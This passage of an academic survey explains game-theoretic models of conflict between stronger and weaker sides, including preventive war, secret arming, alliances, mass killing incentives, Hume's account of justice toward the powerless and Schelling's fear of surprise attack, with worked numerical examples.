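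The example shows that precedent restrains the stronger side least where power is most unequal. A side that will almost certainly never lose has little reason to worry about how a future victor would treat it. The restraint also depends on others knowing how a ruler has treated rivals and acting on that knowledge. If a new ruler would kill his predecessor whatever the predecessor had done, sparing a rival earns no protection.

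Egorov and Sonin find that the incentive to kill a rival is much greater under hereditary rule than in dictatorships where power does not pass within a family. One likely reason is that a dynasty has a limited number of members with a claim to the throne, so killing one can make the ruler safer for more than a short time. Mehmed III had nineteen of his brothers strangled when he became Ottoman sultan in 1595. Later sultans more often spared their brothers but confined them in the palace, where it was hard to raise an army.

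When there are only two sides, the stronger one is like a ruler who has only one possible heir to fear. If it destroys its only rival, no new challenger will appear after a quiet period, and it will never need anyone's mercy. The argument from precedent gives it a reason for restraint only if it expects to meet another party that could one day be stronger than it is.

### When people are worth less than the wealth they share

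Rulers sometimes kill members of a whole group, most of whom will never compete for power. In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) model this as a choice that follows from how a country's wealth is produced and shared. They predict that mass killings are most likely where income from natural resources is large, the population is polarized, institutions constrain how that income is shared, and labour productivity is low.

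A simple example shows why these conditions might go together, although the published model is more detailed. Suppose a group of 6 million holds power over a group of 4 million, and the law requires the government to share $10 billion a year in oil revenue equally per head. The group in power receives $6 billion. Without the other group it would receive all $10 billion, a gain of $1,000 a year for each person removed, but it would lose the taxes and trade that those people's work provides. If that work is worth $3,000 a year per person to the group in power, it is $2,000 a year better off for each person left alive, but if the work is worth only $300, it is $700 worse off.

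A ruler who lives on taxes from farms and workshops destroys his own income by killing the people who run them, whereas an oil well can keep producing after the people living near it are dead. The same reasoning applies to a conqueror deciding what to do with a defeated population, so the weaker side's output is one of its main protections. That protection depends on what the output is worth to the stronger side, so a people that produces plenty for itself but nothing its rulers can tax or buy gains no safety from its work.

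Sharing rules are meant to protect the weaker group, but a guaranteed income can endanger the people who receive it unless something also protects their lives. In the example, the government gains from the other group's deaths because the law ties each group's share of the oil money to its numbers. A government free to keep all the money would gain nothing from those deaths, because it could simply pay the other group nothing.

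Polarization is usually greatest when a population is divided into two large groups of similar size. In the example, a minority of 100,000 would claim only about 1.6% of the oil money. The majority would gain little by removing this minority, but might face much the same consequences, such as foreign sanctions or a wider revolt, as it would for removing a large group. By this reasoning, a very small group is safer than one that takes a large share of what the stronger side wants.

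Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions on data about countries and ethnic groups, and report that the results confirm the importance of oil, gas and diamonds, along with other factors in the model. The group data are valuable because oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways, such as how they are governed, that could themselves lead to violence. The findings support the view that killing responds to material incentives, but they concern governments and groups within a country, so they do not show how a state would treat a foreign enemy it had just defeated.

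### When third parties need the loser

A victor with other rivals has to consider how eliminating the loser would change the balance among the remaining states. Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook's *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986) models this problem with several states that divide a fixed stock of resources. Any coalition with more than half of the resources can overpower the rest. A state is "essential" if some winning coalition would lose its majority without it. Essential states can secure their survival, however weak they are individually, while the others can expect to lose everything.

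Suppose three states hold 40, 35 and 25 units. Any two have a majority, so all three are essential. If the two larger states plan to divide up the smallest, it can hand 10 units to the largest, which then holds exactly half. No coalition can then overpower the largest state, and the middle state will not help it gain even one more unit, because with more than half the largest state could conquer everyone. The smallest state therefore survives with its remaining 15 units.

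Now suppose there are four states, with 40, 35, 23 and 2 units. Any two of the larger three have a majority, so the smallest cannot turn a losing coalition into a winning one. It is therefore not essential, and the others can divide its units among themselves. If one state held 60 units, none of the others would be essential, and it could conquer them all.

For a weak state, then, being useful to another state can matter more than being able to defend itself. The model assumes that states know each other's strength exactly and that the larger coalition always wins without losses. If states were unsure of each other's strength, holding exactly half would be a much less reliable safeguard, because a state thought to hold half might already have enough to conquer the rest.

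Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister-president, acted on a similar concern in 1866. After Prussia defeated Austria, he persuaded a reluctant King William I to make peace without taking any Austrian territory for Prussia. He feared that France would intervene if the war went on, and he thought Prussia might one day want Austria as a partner. In 1879 the two powers, by then the German Empire and Austria-Hungary, formed an alliance. But Prussia did annex Hanover and several smaller German states that had sided with Austria.

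Third parties may also join forces against a victor because of what it did to its last victim. Jervis points out that a state with overwhelming strength makes others apprehensive, and this is especially true of a state that has just destroyed a rival. The prospect of such a coalition restrains the stronger side only while the remaining states could still do it serious harm together.

### Hume on those too weak to resist

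A party so weak that nobody profits from it, fears it or needs it as an ally has none of these protections. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Hume thought that we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently, but that we would not be under "any restraint of justice" towards them. They could have no property or rights against us and would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed.

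Hume reached this conclusion from his view that the rules of justice, such as those on property and promise-keeping, arise because they are useful to people with limited goods and limited generosity. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need property. If one party could take whatever it wanted from another, it would gain nothing by accepting rules that also bound itself. Like Hobbes, Hume gave rough equality of power a central role, but he thought it gave people a reason to be just, whereas Hobbes thought it drove them to fight.

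Hume then turned to real cases. He wrote that humans stand in this relation to animals, and that the superiority of Europeans over the native peoples of America had "tempted us to imagine" the same relation there. Europeans had then thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. Hume's wording suggests he thought they overestimated their superiority. The case also casts doubt on how much protection gentle treatment offers, since by his own account the Europeans abandoned humanity along with justice.

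Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, rejected Hume's conclusion in *Theories of Justice* (1989). He argued that people normally think justice matters most where power is very unequal, because the weak have little else to appeal to. In his view, a theory in which justice stops applying when one party becomes helpless leaves out much of what people mean by the word. Infants, for example, cannot make anyone feel the effects of their resentment, yet most people think that taking an infant orphan's inheritance is unjust as well as unkind.

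A defender of Hume could answer that the orphan lives in a society whose members all have reason to uphold general rules of property, partly because they were once children and may leave children behind. This explains why a powerful group would protect its own helpless members, but not why it would protect Hume's imagined creatures, who are outsiders that no member of the group will ever resemble. Barry's objection therefore still holds for the creatures, whose position is closest to that of a weaker side at the mercy of a foreign power.

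The disagreement is about whether justice is an arrangement that parties make for mutual advantage or a standard that applies whatever their power. If Barry is right, a victor wrongs the people it kills or robs even when they could never have hurt it. The victor therefore has a reason to spare them that does not depend on their output, their allies or its own fear of defeat. It will act on that reason only if it cares enough about justice, and the weaker side may be unable to tell whether it does until it is already defenceless.

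## How the threat of attack changes what the weaker side does

A weaker side often has some choice about whether to start a weapons programme, knowing that doing so may provoke an attack. If its stronger rival could see that choice perfectly, there would be no war, but governments usually hide such programmes. The stronger side may therefore attack a country that is not arming, or fail to attack one that is.

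### Arming in secret

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) analyse this problem as a two-period game. The weaker side first decides whether to pay for new weapons that will be ready only in the second period. The stronger side cannot see this decision, but it has some chance of discovering that the weaker side is arming, and there are no false alarms. The stronger side then either offers a division of what is in dispute or attacks. An attack stops the programme, and the two sides bargain again in the second period with the weaker side no stronger than before. If the weaker side has armed and is not attacked, the weapons arrive and the stronger side has to concede more.

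The outcome depends on how three amounts compare. The effect of arming, E, is the extra value the weaker side could claim in the second period, discounted to the present. Arming costs the weaker side k, and a war in the first period costs the two sides a combined W.

If E is less than k, the weaker side has no reason to arm. If E is more than k but less than W, the weaker side arms and the stronger side allows it, because it would lose more by attacking than it would save. If E is greater than both, the stronger side attacks whenever it knows that the weaker side is arming, so the weaker side does not arm if it is certain to be found out. There is therefore peace in all three cases when arming is always detected, though in the second the weaker side ends up armed.

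Now suppose the stronger side discovers only half of all attempts to arm (s = 0.5), with E = 0.36 and k = 0.1. If the stronger side attacks only when it has evidence, arming is worth 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 to the weaker side. That is more than the cost of 0.1, so the weaker side is tempted to arm. But it cannot arm every time, because the stronger side would then attack even without evidence and the money would be wasted. The stronger side cannot attack every time either, because the weaker side would then never arm and an attack would have nothing to prevent.

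In equilibrium, neither side is predictable. The weaker side arms with probability

1 / [s + (1 − s)E/W],

and a stronger side that has found no evidence holds back with probability

k / [(1 − s)E].

If the cost of war is 0.2, the weaker side arms with probability 0.71. The stronger side always attacks when it finds evidence of arming, and attacks with probability 0.44 when it finds none. The probability of war is 0.64, and in 20% of wars the weaker side was not arming.

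| Cost of war (W) | Probability that the weaker side arms | Probability of war | Share of wars against a side that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 6% |
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 20% |
| 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 66% |

*Results when arming has an effect of 0.36 and costs 0.1, and the stronger side discovers half of all attempts.*

A lower cost of war deters arming and makes war somewhat less likely, but a larger share of attacks are mistaken. When the cost is 0.2, a stronger side without evidence gains by attacking only if it puts the chance of a secret programme above 56%. When the cost is 0.05, that threshold is only 14%, so the weaker side can seldom risk arming. The share of mistaken attacks rises because the weaker side more often has not armed, yet its chance of being attacked when it does not arm is 44% in every row of the table.

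In the last row, war costs less than arming. Debs and Monteiro think the reverse is more plausible, but the formulas hold either way, and the rows above show the same trend.

In this equilibrium, the weaker side gains nothing from secrecy. On average it ends up with what it would have had if it could not arm, because its gains from occasional success only offset its losses from failure. The stronger side does as badly as if it attacked every time, so it bears the full losses of war. If the weaker side could commit to not arming and prove that it was complying, it would be no worse off, and the stronger side would lose 0.2 less in the second row of the table.

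As intelligence improves, mistaken wars become rare well before war itself does. With W = 0.2 and no chance of discovery, the probability of war is 0.72 and 44% of wars are mistaken. With a 70% chance of discovery, only 2% of wars are mistaken, but the probability of war is still 0.60. Over this range, the weaker side arms more often as detection improves, because finding no evidence reassures the stronger side more and it takes more arming to make that side suspicious. Once the chance of discovery passes about 72%, the weaker side no longer gains from arming and the danger of war disappears.

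### Why concessions can make an attack more attractive

The stronger side might instead reward its rival for staying unarmed. Debs and Monteiro examine this possibility in a version of the game with no final period. In this version, the weaker side's new weapons are permanent, but an attack stops it from arming for only a certain number of periods.

Because the weapons last, the weaker side is much more tempted to arm. Suppose the effect of arming is again 0.36, but now in every later period, and δ = 0.95. The chance of discovery would have to be almost 99% to deter arming without concessions.

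A concession is worth accepting only if it gives the weaker side more in each period than fighting would, so that the weaker side has something to lose if its rival catches it arming. With a 50% chance of discovery, the concession has to be about 0.18 per period. But a stronger side that concedes this much also has more to gain from war, which can stop the arming without any concession. An attack that costs 0.2 and stops the arming for ten periods costs an average of only about 0.02 per period, and one that stops it for a single period costs about 0.10 per period. Both are less than 0.18, so the stronger side would rather fight from time to time than keep making concessions, and the weaker side cannot rely on them.

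Better detection can make a bargain possible when it otherwise would not be, because the weaker side then needs a smaller concession. With a 90% chance of discovery, it needs only about 0.03 per period. The stronger side is willing to make this concession if an attack would stop the arming for six periods or fewer, but not if an attack would stop it for longer.

Greater patience does not always help, because a more patient weaker side places more value on the weapons it is giving up and so demands larger concessions. A longer-lasting attack has much the same effect as one that is less burdensome for the attacker. Both widen the range of conditions in which war can happen, and within that range they make war less frequent but more likely to be mistaken.

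### Leaving the stronger side in doubt

In Debs and Monteiro's game, a weaker side that is not arming would be safest if it could prove that it is not. This holds only if the stronger side attacks to prevent a threat. If it attacks because its target is defenceless, proof of weakness makes an attack more likely. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, analyse a stronger side that may attack for this second reason, and find that letting its rival keep its arsenal secret can leave both sides better off.

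In the model, the weaker side decides whether to invest in advanced weapons. The investment may fail, and only the weaker side knows the result. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The stronger side's leader is one of three types. A dove would not attack even an unarmed country, a hawk attacks whether or not the other side is armed, and an opportunist attacks a country he knows to be unarmed but normally leaves an armed one alone.

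Baliga and Sjöström assume a small chance that the weaker side's leader is "crazy", meaning that he might, for example, share weapons with terrorists. If a country reveals its weapons when nobody expects it to, the stronger side may conclude that its leader is crazy and attack. This gives armed countries a reason to stay silent. Otherwise they might be expected to reveal their weapons, and silence would amount to an admission of weakness. Their silence therefore protects unarmed countries. Saddam Hussein apparently counted on this kind of protection when he refused to remove all doubt about Iraq's weapons.

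Weapons can deter an opportunist from attacking the weaker side, and they make an attack less damaging. Secrecy removes the deterrent effect, because the stronger side does not know about the weapons when it decides whether to attack. The weaker side therefore has less reason to arm if its weapons are secret.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the stronger side's leader is a dove with probability 0.3, an opportunist with probability 0.6 and a hawk with probability 0.1. An attack lowers the weaker side's payoff by 1 if that side is unarmed and by 0.6 if it is armed. A weapons programme lowers the payoff by 0.08 and succeeds with probability 0.4.

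If the stronger side can see the result of the weapons programme, an unarmed country expects to lose 0.7 and an armed one only 0.06, because only a hawk would attack it. The programme is then worth 0.4 × 0.64, or about 0.26, and the weaker side always invests. If nobody can see the result, the weapons reduce the loss from an attack by 0.4 but do not prevent one. The programme is then worth 0.16 times the probability of attack, so investing is worthwhile only if an attack is more likely than not. If the weaker side never invested, more opportunists would attack and investing would become worthwhile. When an equilibrium with occasional investment exists, the probability of attack is exactly one half.

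Including the cost of the programme, the weaker side expects to lose 0.52 when everything is visible and 0.50 when nothing is, so it slightly prefers secrecy. If the programme cost twice as much but succeeded eight times in ten, the weaker side would expect to lose only 0.35 under full visibility and still 0.50 under secrecy. A rival's doubt is most useful to a country whose weapons programme will probably fail. A country that expects to succeed would rather be open with its rival, provided openness is common enough that it doesn't make the country's leader look dangerous.

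The stronger side also has reasons to prefer not knowing whether the weaker side is armed. Doves and hawks would act the same way whatever inspectors found, so secrecy matters to them only because it may discourage arming. Opportunists want to know whether the target is armed, but even they prefer secrecy if it discourages arming enough, which it does only if the weapons are expensive. Without inspections, the stronger side also can't single out an unarmed rival to attack, so forgoing them acts as a promise of restraint that it could not keep if it had the information.

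When opportunists prefer inspections, demanding them can reveal the stronger side's intentions. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which only some opportunists send a tough message demanding inspections. The weaker side responds by arming, because these opportunists would attack if they found it defenceless. Doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message, hoping to keep the weaker side unarmed. This equilibrium exists only if a conciliatory leader is sufficiently likely to be a dove. Otherwise the weaker side would arm after either message.

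The two models support opposite policies on openness because they assume different motives and timing. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the stronger side strikes while the weapons are still under construction, and it gains nothing from attacking a rival that it knows is not building any. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the stronger side decides whether to attack only after the programme has succeeded or failed, and some of its possible leaders would gain from attacking an unarmed rival. The value of openness to a weaker side therefore depends on whether its rival fears the weapons or wants something that the weapons would protect.

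### Finding an ally

A weaker side can also gain strength by joining an alliance. Unlike a secret weapons programme, an alliance usually involves negotiations that its target can see. In *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, Benson and Smith (2021) ask why such a large and visible shift in power so rarely provokes a preventive attack.

In one model, a weaker side and a prospective ally try in each period to bring an alliance into force, and they succeed with probability r. If they fail, the weaker side makes the stronger side an offer for that period. The stronger side can accept the offer or start a war, which would permanently block the alliance. Because the alliance would reduce what the stronger side can later demand, the weaker side has to offer the stronger side something extra until the alliance takes effect.

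If w is what war is worth per period to the stronger side before the alliance, and w′ is what it is worth afterwards, the extra payments can keep the peace as long as

r(w − w′) ≤ (1 − δ)(1 − w)/δ.

The left side combines the speed of the alliance with the size of the shift in power. The right side reflects the most the weaker side can offer in advance, which is everything in dispute.

In the earlier example, war is worth 0.72 to the stronger side and 0.08 to the weaker. If an alliance would lower the stronger side's figure to 0.62, and δ = 0.95, the dividing line is r = 0.147. If r = 0.1, the weaker side can keep the peace by offering 0.91 in each period until the alliance comes into force. It gets only 0.09 per period while it waits, but 0.38 per period afterwards.

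If r = 0.2, even an offer of everything is not enough. The stronger side attacks unless the allies succeed at the first attempt, so the probability of war is 0.8. Above the dividing line, a faster alliance makes war less likely because it is more likely to be in force before the stronger side can act. The probability of war falls to 0.5 when r is 0.5 and to 0.1 when r is 0.9. War is therefore most likely when the alliance is just fast enough to make an attack worthwhile.

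The allies can often do better by forming a more limited alliance. With r = 0.2, peace becomes possible again if the alliance lowers the stronger side's war value by 0.07 instead of 0.10. The weaker side can then expect an average of about 0.29 per period in present terms, compared with 0.14 if the allies insist on the full alliance and risk war. These figures exclude the cost of setting up the alliance.

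This may help explain why such wars are rare. In a survey of wars between 1817 and 2007, Benson and Smith found little evidence that any were started to prevent an alliance. They give the example of German unification in 1990, when loans and limits on NATO troops helped win Soviet consent to a united Germany inside the alliance. Their explanation is hard to separate from the simpler one that few alliances change the likely outcome of a war enough to make fighting worthwhile. If they are right, the weaker side can reduce the danger, since it can often control how much an alliance promises and how soon it takes effect.

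### Deciding how far to go

A weaker side that wants to grow stronger can also try to stop just before the point at which its rival would go to war. But it may not know where that point is, particularly if its rival can respond without going to war. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, calls such responses "hassling". They include air strikes on a single weapons site and cyberattacks, such as those Israel used in 2007 to destroy a reactor in Syria.

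In Schram's model, the weaker side chooses how much to grow. The stronger side sees this choice and can then accept the growth, go to war at once or use limited strikes to reduce the growth. The weaker side knows only roughly how good its rival is at limited strikes. The better the stronger side is at them, the more growth it will tolerate before it prefers war, because it can easily undo some of that growth.

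Suppose the two sides would together lose 0.2 by going to war, and the stronger side loses h²/F by using limited strikes to reduce the weaker side's growth by h, where a higher F means greater skill at such strikes. If the stronger side uses limited strikes at all, it does best to reduce the growth by F/2. It prefers this to war as long as the weaker side's chance of winning has risen by no more than 0.2 + F/4.

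The weaker side thinks there is a four in five chance that its rival is skilled (F = 0.2) and a one in five chance that it is less skilled (F = 0.1). Neither kind of rival goes to war if the weaker side grows by 0.225, but the less skilled kind does if it grows by 0.25. The weaker side does better with the smaller growth, which gives it on average 0.135 more than a war would, compared with 0.12 for the larger growth.

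Now suppose the stronger side's abilities improve, and F rises to 0.4 for the skilled kind and 0.12 for the less skilled kind. The weaker side could still avoid war by growing by 0.23, but a skilled rival would then undo 0.2 of that growth, leaving only 0.03. Growing by 0.30 leaves 0.10 after a skilled rival's strikes, but leads to war with a less skilled one. The riskier choice is now better for the weaker side, so the probability of war rises from zero to one in five.

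Neither side gains from the improvement. A skilled rival used to do 0.025 better than war but now does no better, and a less skilled rival gets only the value of war in both cases. The weaker side's average gain over war falls from 0.135 to 0.08. Schram calls this a deterrence failure and uses it to interpret Saddam Hussein's defiance of weapons inspectors before 2003, on the theory that limited American bombing in 1998 had led Saddam to expect a similarly limited response.

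Improved strikes can also hurt the stronger side by making it more predictable. If F rises from 0.1 to 0.18 for the less skilled kind but only from 0.2 to 0.22 for the skilled kind, the two become more alike, so the weaker side can plan for them more easily and safely grow by 0.245 instead of 0.225. The skilled kind loses most of the advantage it had from the weaker side's fear of facing the less skilled kind, and its gain over war falls from 0.025 to 0.01.

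Better strikes do not always have such effects. Schram notes that if the stronger side could reliably destroy a weapons programme at almost no cost, its rival might decide that the programme was not worth starting. The danger comes from improvements that let the stronger side tolerate more growth by its rival but do not make that growth pointless. A rival's skill at limited strikes is therefore a poor guide to how safely the weaker side can keep growing, since that rival may still choose war.

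### Going to war to escape limits on growth

A stronger side that can hold back its rival's economy may not need to attack to prevent a power shift. It can restrict trade, withhold raw materials, or take much of what the rival produces. However, *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) shows that these measures can give the weaker side a reason to attack.

In the earlier models of power shifts, the prize has a fixed size, so peace is always less wasteful than war. A growing side has no reason to start a war because its position will improve if it waits. Monteiro and Debs let the size of the prize depend on how much the weaker side invests. Once the weaker side has invested, the stronger side can demand a share of the product, and the weaker side must either hand it over or fight. The weaker side therefore invests less than it would if it could keep everything it made, which economists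 call a hold-up problem.

Suppose that an investment of I produces goods worth 2√I. A country that keeps everything it produces does best by investing 1 and producing 2, for a net gain of 1. A weaker side with a one in ten chance of winning a war can expect to keep only a tenth of any extra output, so it does best by investing 0.01. It produces 0.2 and keeps 0.02, for a net gain of 0.01. This leaves out the cost of war, which weakens its bargaining position further. In peace, the two sides together gain a net 0.19, when they could have gained 1.

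If the weaker side won, it would be free to invest fully. A one in ten chance of gaining 1 is worth 0.1, ten times what it can expect from peace, so it may prefer to fight if its losses from the war would be small enough. The stronger side could also gain by fighting, since it would win nine times in ten and could then put its rival's resources to full use.

In a version of the model with two periods, war happens if the discounted loss from poor investment in the second period is greater than the cost of fighting. Let p be the weaker side's chance of winning in that period and c the cost of war to both sides together in each period. In the example, war happens if

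δ(1 − p)² > (1 + δ)c.

| Weaker side's chance of winning (p) | War happens if its cost per period is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 |

*Limits for the example, with δ = 0.95.*

Weakness therefore makes war more likely in this setting, even though it makes victory less likely. A very weak country can protect so little of what it produces that it barely invests, so in peacetime it forgoes most of what it could have produced. Even a country whose power is rising may go to war if it will still be weak in the second period. The stronger side cannot solve the problem by promising to take less, because once the weaker side has invested, the stronger side gains by taking as much as it can.

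Fear of the weaker side's future strength can make the problem worse. If economic growth brings military power, taking wealth from a rival today also weakens its bargaining position later. But a somewhat stronger rival would invest more and leave more to take. Monteiro and Debs find that the stronger side gains from keeping its rival weak when the rival is already strong enough that the loss of bargaining power would outweigh the extra output. In a version of the model with no final period, the expectation of war can also bring war about. The stronger side expects a war and takes all it can, so the weaker side invests little, and peacetime output is then so low that war is worth the losses it causes.

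Monteiro and Debs apply the argument to Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941, after an American embargo had cut off much of its oil, although they accept that other causes mattered. In the model, the victor permanently escapes all outside constraints, which makes war look more attractive to a weak country than it usually is. Many poor countries depend on much richer ones for trade and never consider fighting them.

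The model suggests that such a war is less likely if the weaker side has secure access to resources of its own, or if trade rules make it expensive for the stronger side to single out one country for restrictions. Secure access makes the weaker side harder to hold back, so it can invest with more confidence. A stronger side that relies on economic pressure to stay ahead may therefore be safer with limits on how much pressure it can apply.

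## Fear of surprise attack between unequal sides

A stronger side that attacks to stop its rival's growth, or a weaker side that attacks to escape economic pressure, would do so even if it knew the other side had no plans to attack. War can also break out between two sides that both want peace, if each fears the other is about to strike.

### Fear of the other side's fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he suspects the burglar thinks this.

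A small fear of surprise attack on each side seems likely to grow as each allows for the other's fear. Schelling asked whether this could happen between rational opponents. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a war that both start at once 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. Both sides prefer peace, so this is an assurance game. Each side has some probability P of attacking when it should not, perhaps by mistake or because it secretly prefers war. Both sides know both probabilities.

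If B intends to hold back but may attack anyway with probability P, holding back is worth (1 − P) − 0.5P to A, and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − P). A should therefore hold back if P is below 0.5. If a successful surprise attack is worth h and suffering one is worth −h, A should hold back if P is below 1 − h.

When P is 0.2 for both sides, neither attacks deliberately. Each has some reason to fear the other but not enough to justify an attack, and each knows that the other is in the same position. If P is 0.8 for one side and 0.2 for the other, the side facing the more dangerous opponent attacks in self-defence. Its opponent foresees this and attacks too. Schelling concluded that between opponents who calculate in this way, mutual fear either adds nothing to the original danger or makes war certain.

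A small fear of attack can grow step by step if fear itself makes a side more likely to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has a 5% chance of attacking even without fear, and that fear adds nine tenths of the chance that side sees of the other attacking. Each side's chance rises to 9.5% in response to the other's 5%, then to 13.6%, and eventually levels off at 50%. If fear adds only one tenth for the stronger side because it is calmer, the chances level off at about 6% for the stronger side and 10% for the weaker side, although the weaker side is as nervous as before.

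Schelling found a similar effect between rational sides that rely on imperfect warning systems. A radar operator may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. The more a side fears an attack, the more false alarms it will accept to avoid missing a real attack, and any false alarm may lead it to attack. This puts its rival in greater danger, so the rival makes its own system more sensitive too. Both would be better off with less sensitive systems, but neither can easily check how the other's commanders would interpret a doubtful signal.

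Schelling suggested that a side might give up some of its own ability to achieve surprise, as long as its rival could see that it had done so. If winning were worth 2 and peace 1, and P were 0.2 for both sides, peace would require each side's chance of achieving surprise to be below 0.4. He also thought that the richer side might do well to pay for improvements to the other's warning system.

### When the advantage of striking first rules out a settlement

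Schelling's two sides have nothing to divide between them. Powell adds an advantage of striking first to the bargaining model and works out when it leaves no safe settlement. Let the weaker side's chance of winning be p + f if it attacks first and p − f if the stronger side does. The weaker side prefers a share x to attacking if

x > (p + f)(1 − d),

and the stronger side prefers the remainder to attacking if

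1 − x > (1 − p + f)(1 − d).

Together, the two sides therefore demand at least (1 + 2f)(1 − d). If that is more than 1, every possible division gives at least one of them a reason to attack. This happens when

2f(1 − d) > d.

For example, suppose the sides are equal, war destroys a tenth of the value (d = 0.1), and striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 (f = 0.1). Each side can expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 from striking first, so peace would have to give them at least 1.08 in total, but there is only 1 to share. They cannot both strike first, and a war would leave them only 0.9 between them. Both would do better to keep the peace, but neither can rely on the other's promise not to attack.

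Powell points out that this is the same commitment problem that a power shift creates. A side that keeps bargaining gives its rival the chance to strike first, which would raise the rival's chance of winning by 2f. The condition is the same as for very patient parties facing a power shift, with 2f in place of Δ.

Because a probability cannot be negative, p − f must be at least zero, so f cannot exceed p. The stronger side gains little from surprising an opponent that would almost certainly lose anyway. Replacing f with its highest possible value, p, shows that no advantage of striking first can rule out a settlement if

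p ≤ d / [2(1 − d)].

| Share destroyed by war (d) | Highest p at which a safe settlement always exists |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 |
| 0.10 | 0.056 |
| 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 0.30 | 0.214 |

If the weaker side has a one in twenty chance of winning and d = 0.1, f can be at most 0.05. At that maximum, the weaker side demands 0.09 and the stronger 0.90, so a settlement is just possible. If the weaker side's chance and f are both 0.1, the two sides together demand 1.08 and no settlement is safe.

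In this model, extreme asymmetry removes the danger of pre-emption, but how extreme it has to be depends on how much war destroys. As Schub argued, a war against a much weaker opponent usually destroys less. If d falls to 0.02, a one in twenty chance of the weaker side winning is no longer low enough to remove the danger. Growing inequality therefore removes the danger only if the weaker side's chance of winning falls far enough to offset the drop in destruction.

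The limit on f also depends on the assumption that striking first helps both sides equally. A weaker side may rely much more on surprise. Suppose that striking first would raise its chance of winning from 0.05 to 0.40, while being attacked first would lower it only to 0. With d = 0.1, the weaker side demands 0.36 and the stronger side 0.90. These add up to more than 1, so no settlement is safe even though the sides are extremely unequal. The stronger side can reduce this danger by making its forces able to survive an attack.

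Powell's condition also leaves out uncertainty about what the other side will do. A weaker side that expects the stronger one to destroy it has nothing to lose by striking, even if a settlement exists that both should prefer. Suppose the weaker side holds 0.1, with p = 0.05, f = 0.03 and d = 0.1. Striking first is worth 0.072 to it, and being attacked first is worth 0.018. It therefore strikes if it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 34%, even though it would win only 8% of the time. A stronger side that recognizes this also has a reason to strike first.

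### How a few aggressors can frighten everyone

Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that when two sides are unsure of each other's aims, even a tiny chance of facing an aggressor can make both arm.

Each side decides whether to arm without knowing the other's decision. Arming has a cost c, which includes political and moral costs and varies from one leader to another. Leaders know their own cost but not their rival's. A side that stays unarmed loses L if its rival arms, and a side that arms alone gains a small amount g. If q is the probability that the rival arms, a leader arms when

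c < (1 − q)g + qL.

A leader whose cost is below g arms whatever the rival does. All other leaders would prefer that neither side armed, and they arm only out of fear.

Suppose costs range evenly from 0 to 10, with L = 12 and g = 0.1. Only 1% of leaders would arm against a rival they knew to be unarmed. But that 1% is enough to make leaders with slightly higher costs arm too, which raises the share to 2.2%. This frightens leaders with even higher costs, and so on.

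| Rounds of reasoning | Share of leaders who arm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 9.7% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 15 | 80% |
| 17 | 100% |

In the only equilibrium, both sides always arm, although in 98% of pairs both leaders would prefer that neither did. Fear grows here, unlike in Schelling's example with known probabilities, because leaders differ in how reluctant they are to arm, so each small increase in fear leads more of them to arm.

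Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone arms, however small g is, if the share of leaders with costs below c is at least c/L for every c. The fear can stop spreading if low costs are rare. If the share with costs below c is (c/10)² and g = 1, 1% of leaders would again arm regardless, but fear need not raise the share above about 1.3%. It can also stop spreading if everyone knows one side's preferences. In the evenly spread example, if both sides knew that one leader's cost was above 0.22, there would be an equilibrium in which that leader did not arm and the other armed only if he was an aggressor.

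Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which talking helps, even though every leader wants the rival to stay unarmed and would say anything to achieve this. Before deciding whether to arm, each leader sends either a conciliatory or an aggressive message. The leaders most and least inclined to arm send conciliatory messages, and those in between send aggressive ones.

After two aggressive messages, neither side arms, because each leader has shown that he is not among those most inclined to arm. If the messages differ, both sides arm. After two conciliatory messages, only the leaders most inclined to arm do so, having sent the message to catch trusting rivals unarmed. The leaders least inclined to arm also send conciliatory messages, despite this risk, because an aggressive message would draw them into more arms races. Those in between care most about matching their rival, so they send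 an aggressive message, which ensures that they will know what the rival is going to do.

In the evenly spread example, about 15% of leaders send a conciliatory message and arm anyway, 5% send an aggressive message and 80% are sincerely conciliatory. Neither side arms in about 63% of cases, both arm in 12%, and one arms alone in 24%. If g were only 0.001, so that one leader in 10,000 would arm regardless, neither side would arm in about 95% of cases.

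Talk does not always help, because there is also an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages. If the choice is whether to attack and striking first brings a large advantage, most leaders may want to attack even a peaceful rival, and no message can then remove the temptation. A conciliatory message can also be deceitful. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who in 1935 agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of Britain's but did not intend to respect the treaties he signed.

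### How unequal arsenals affect fear

Baliga and Sjöström treat the two sides alike. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) ask how equal and unequal arsenals affect the chances of peace when neither side can be sure how the other sees the situation.

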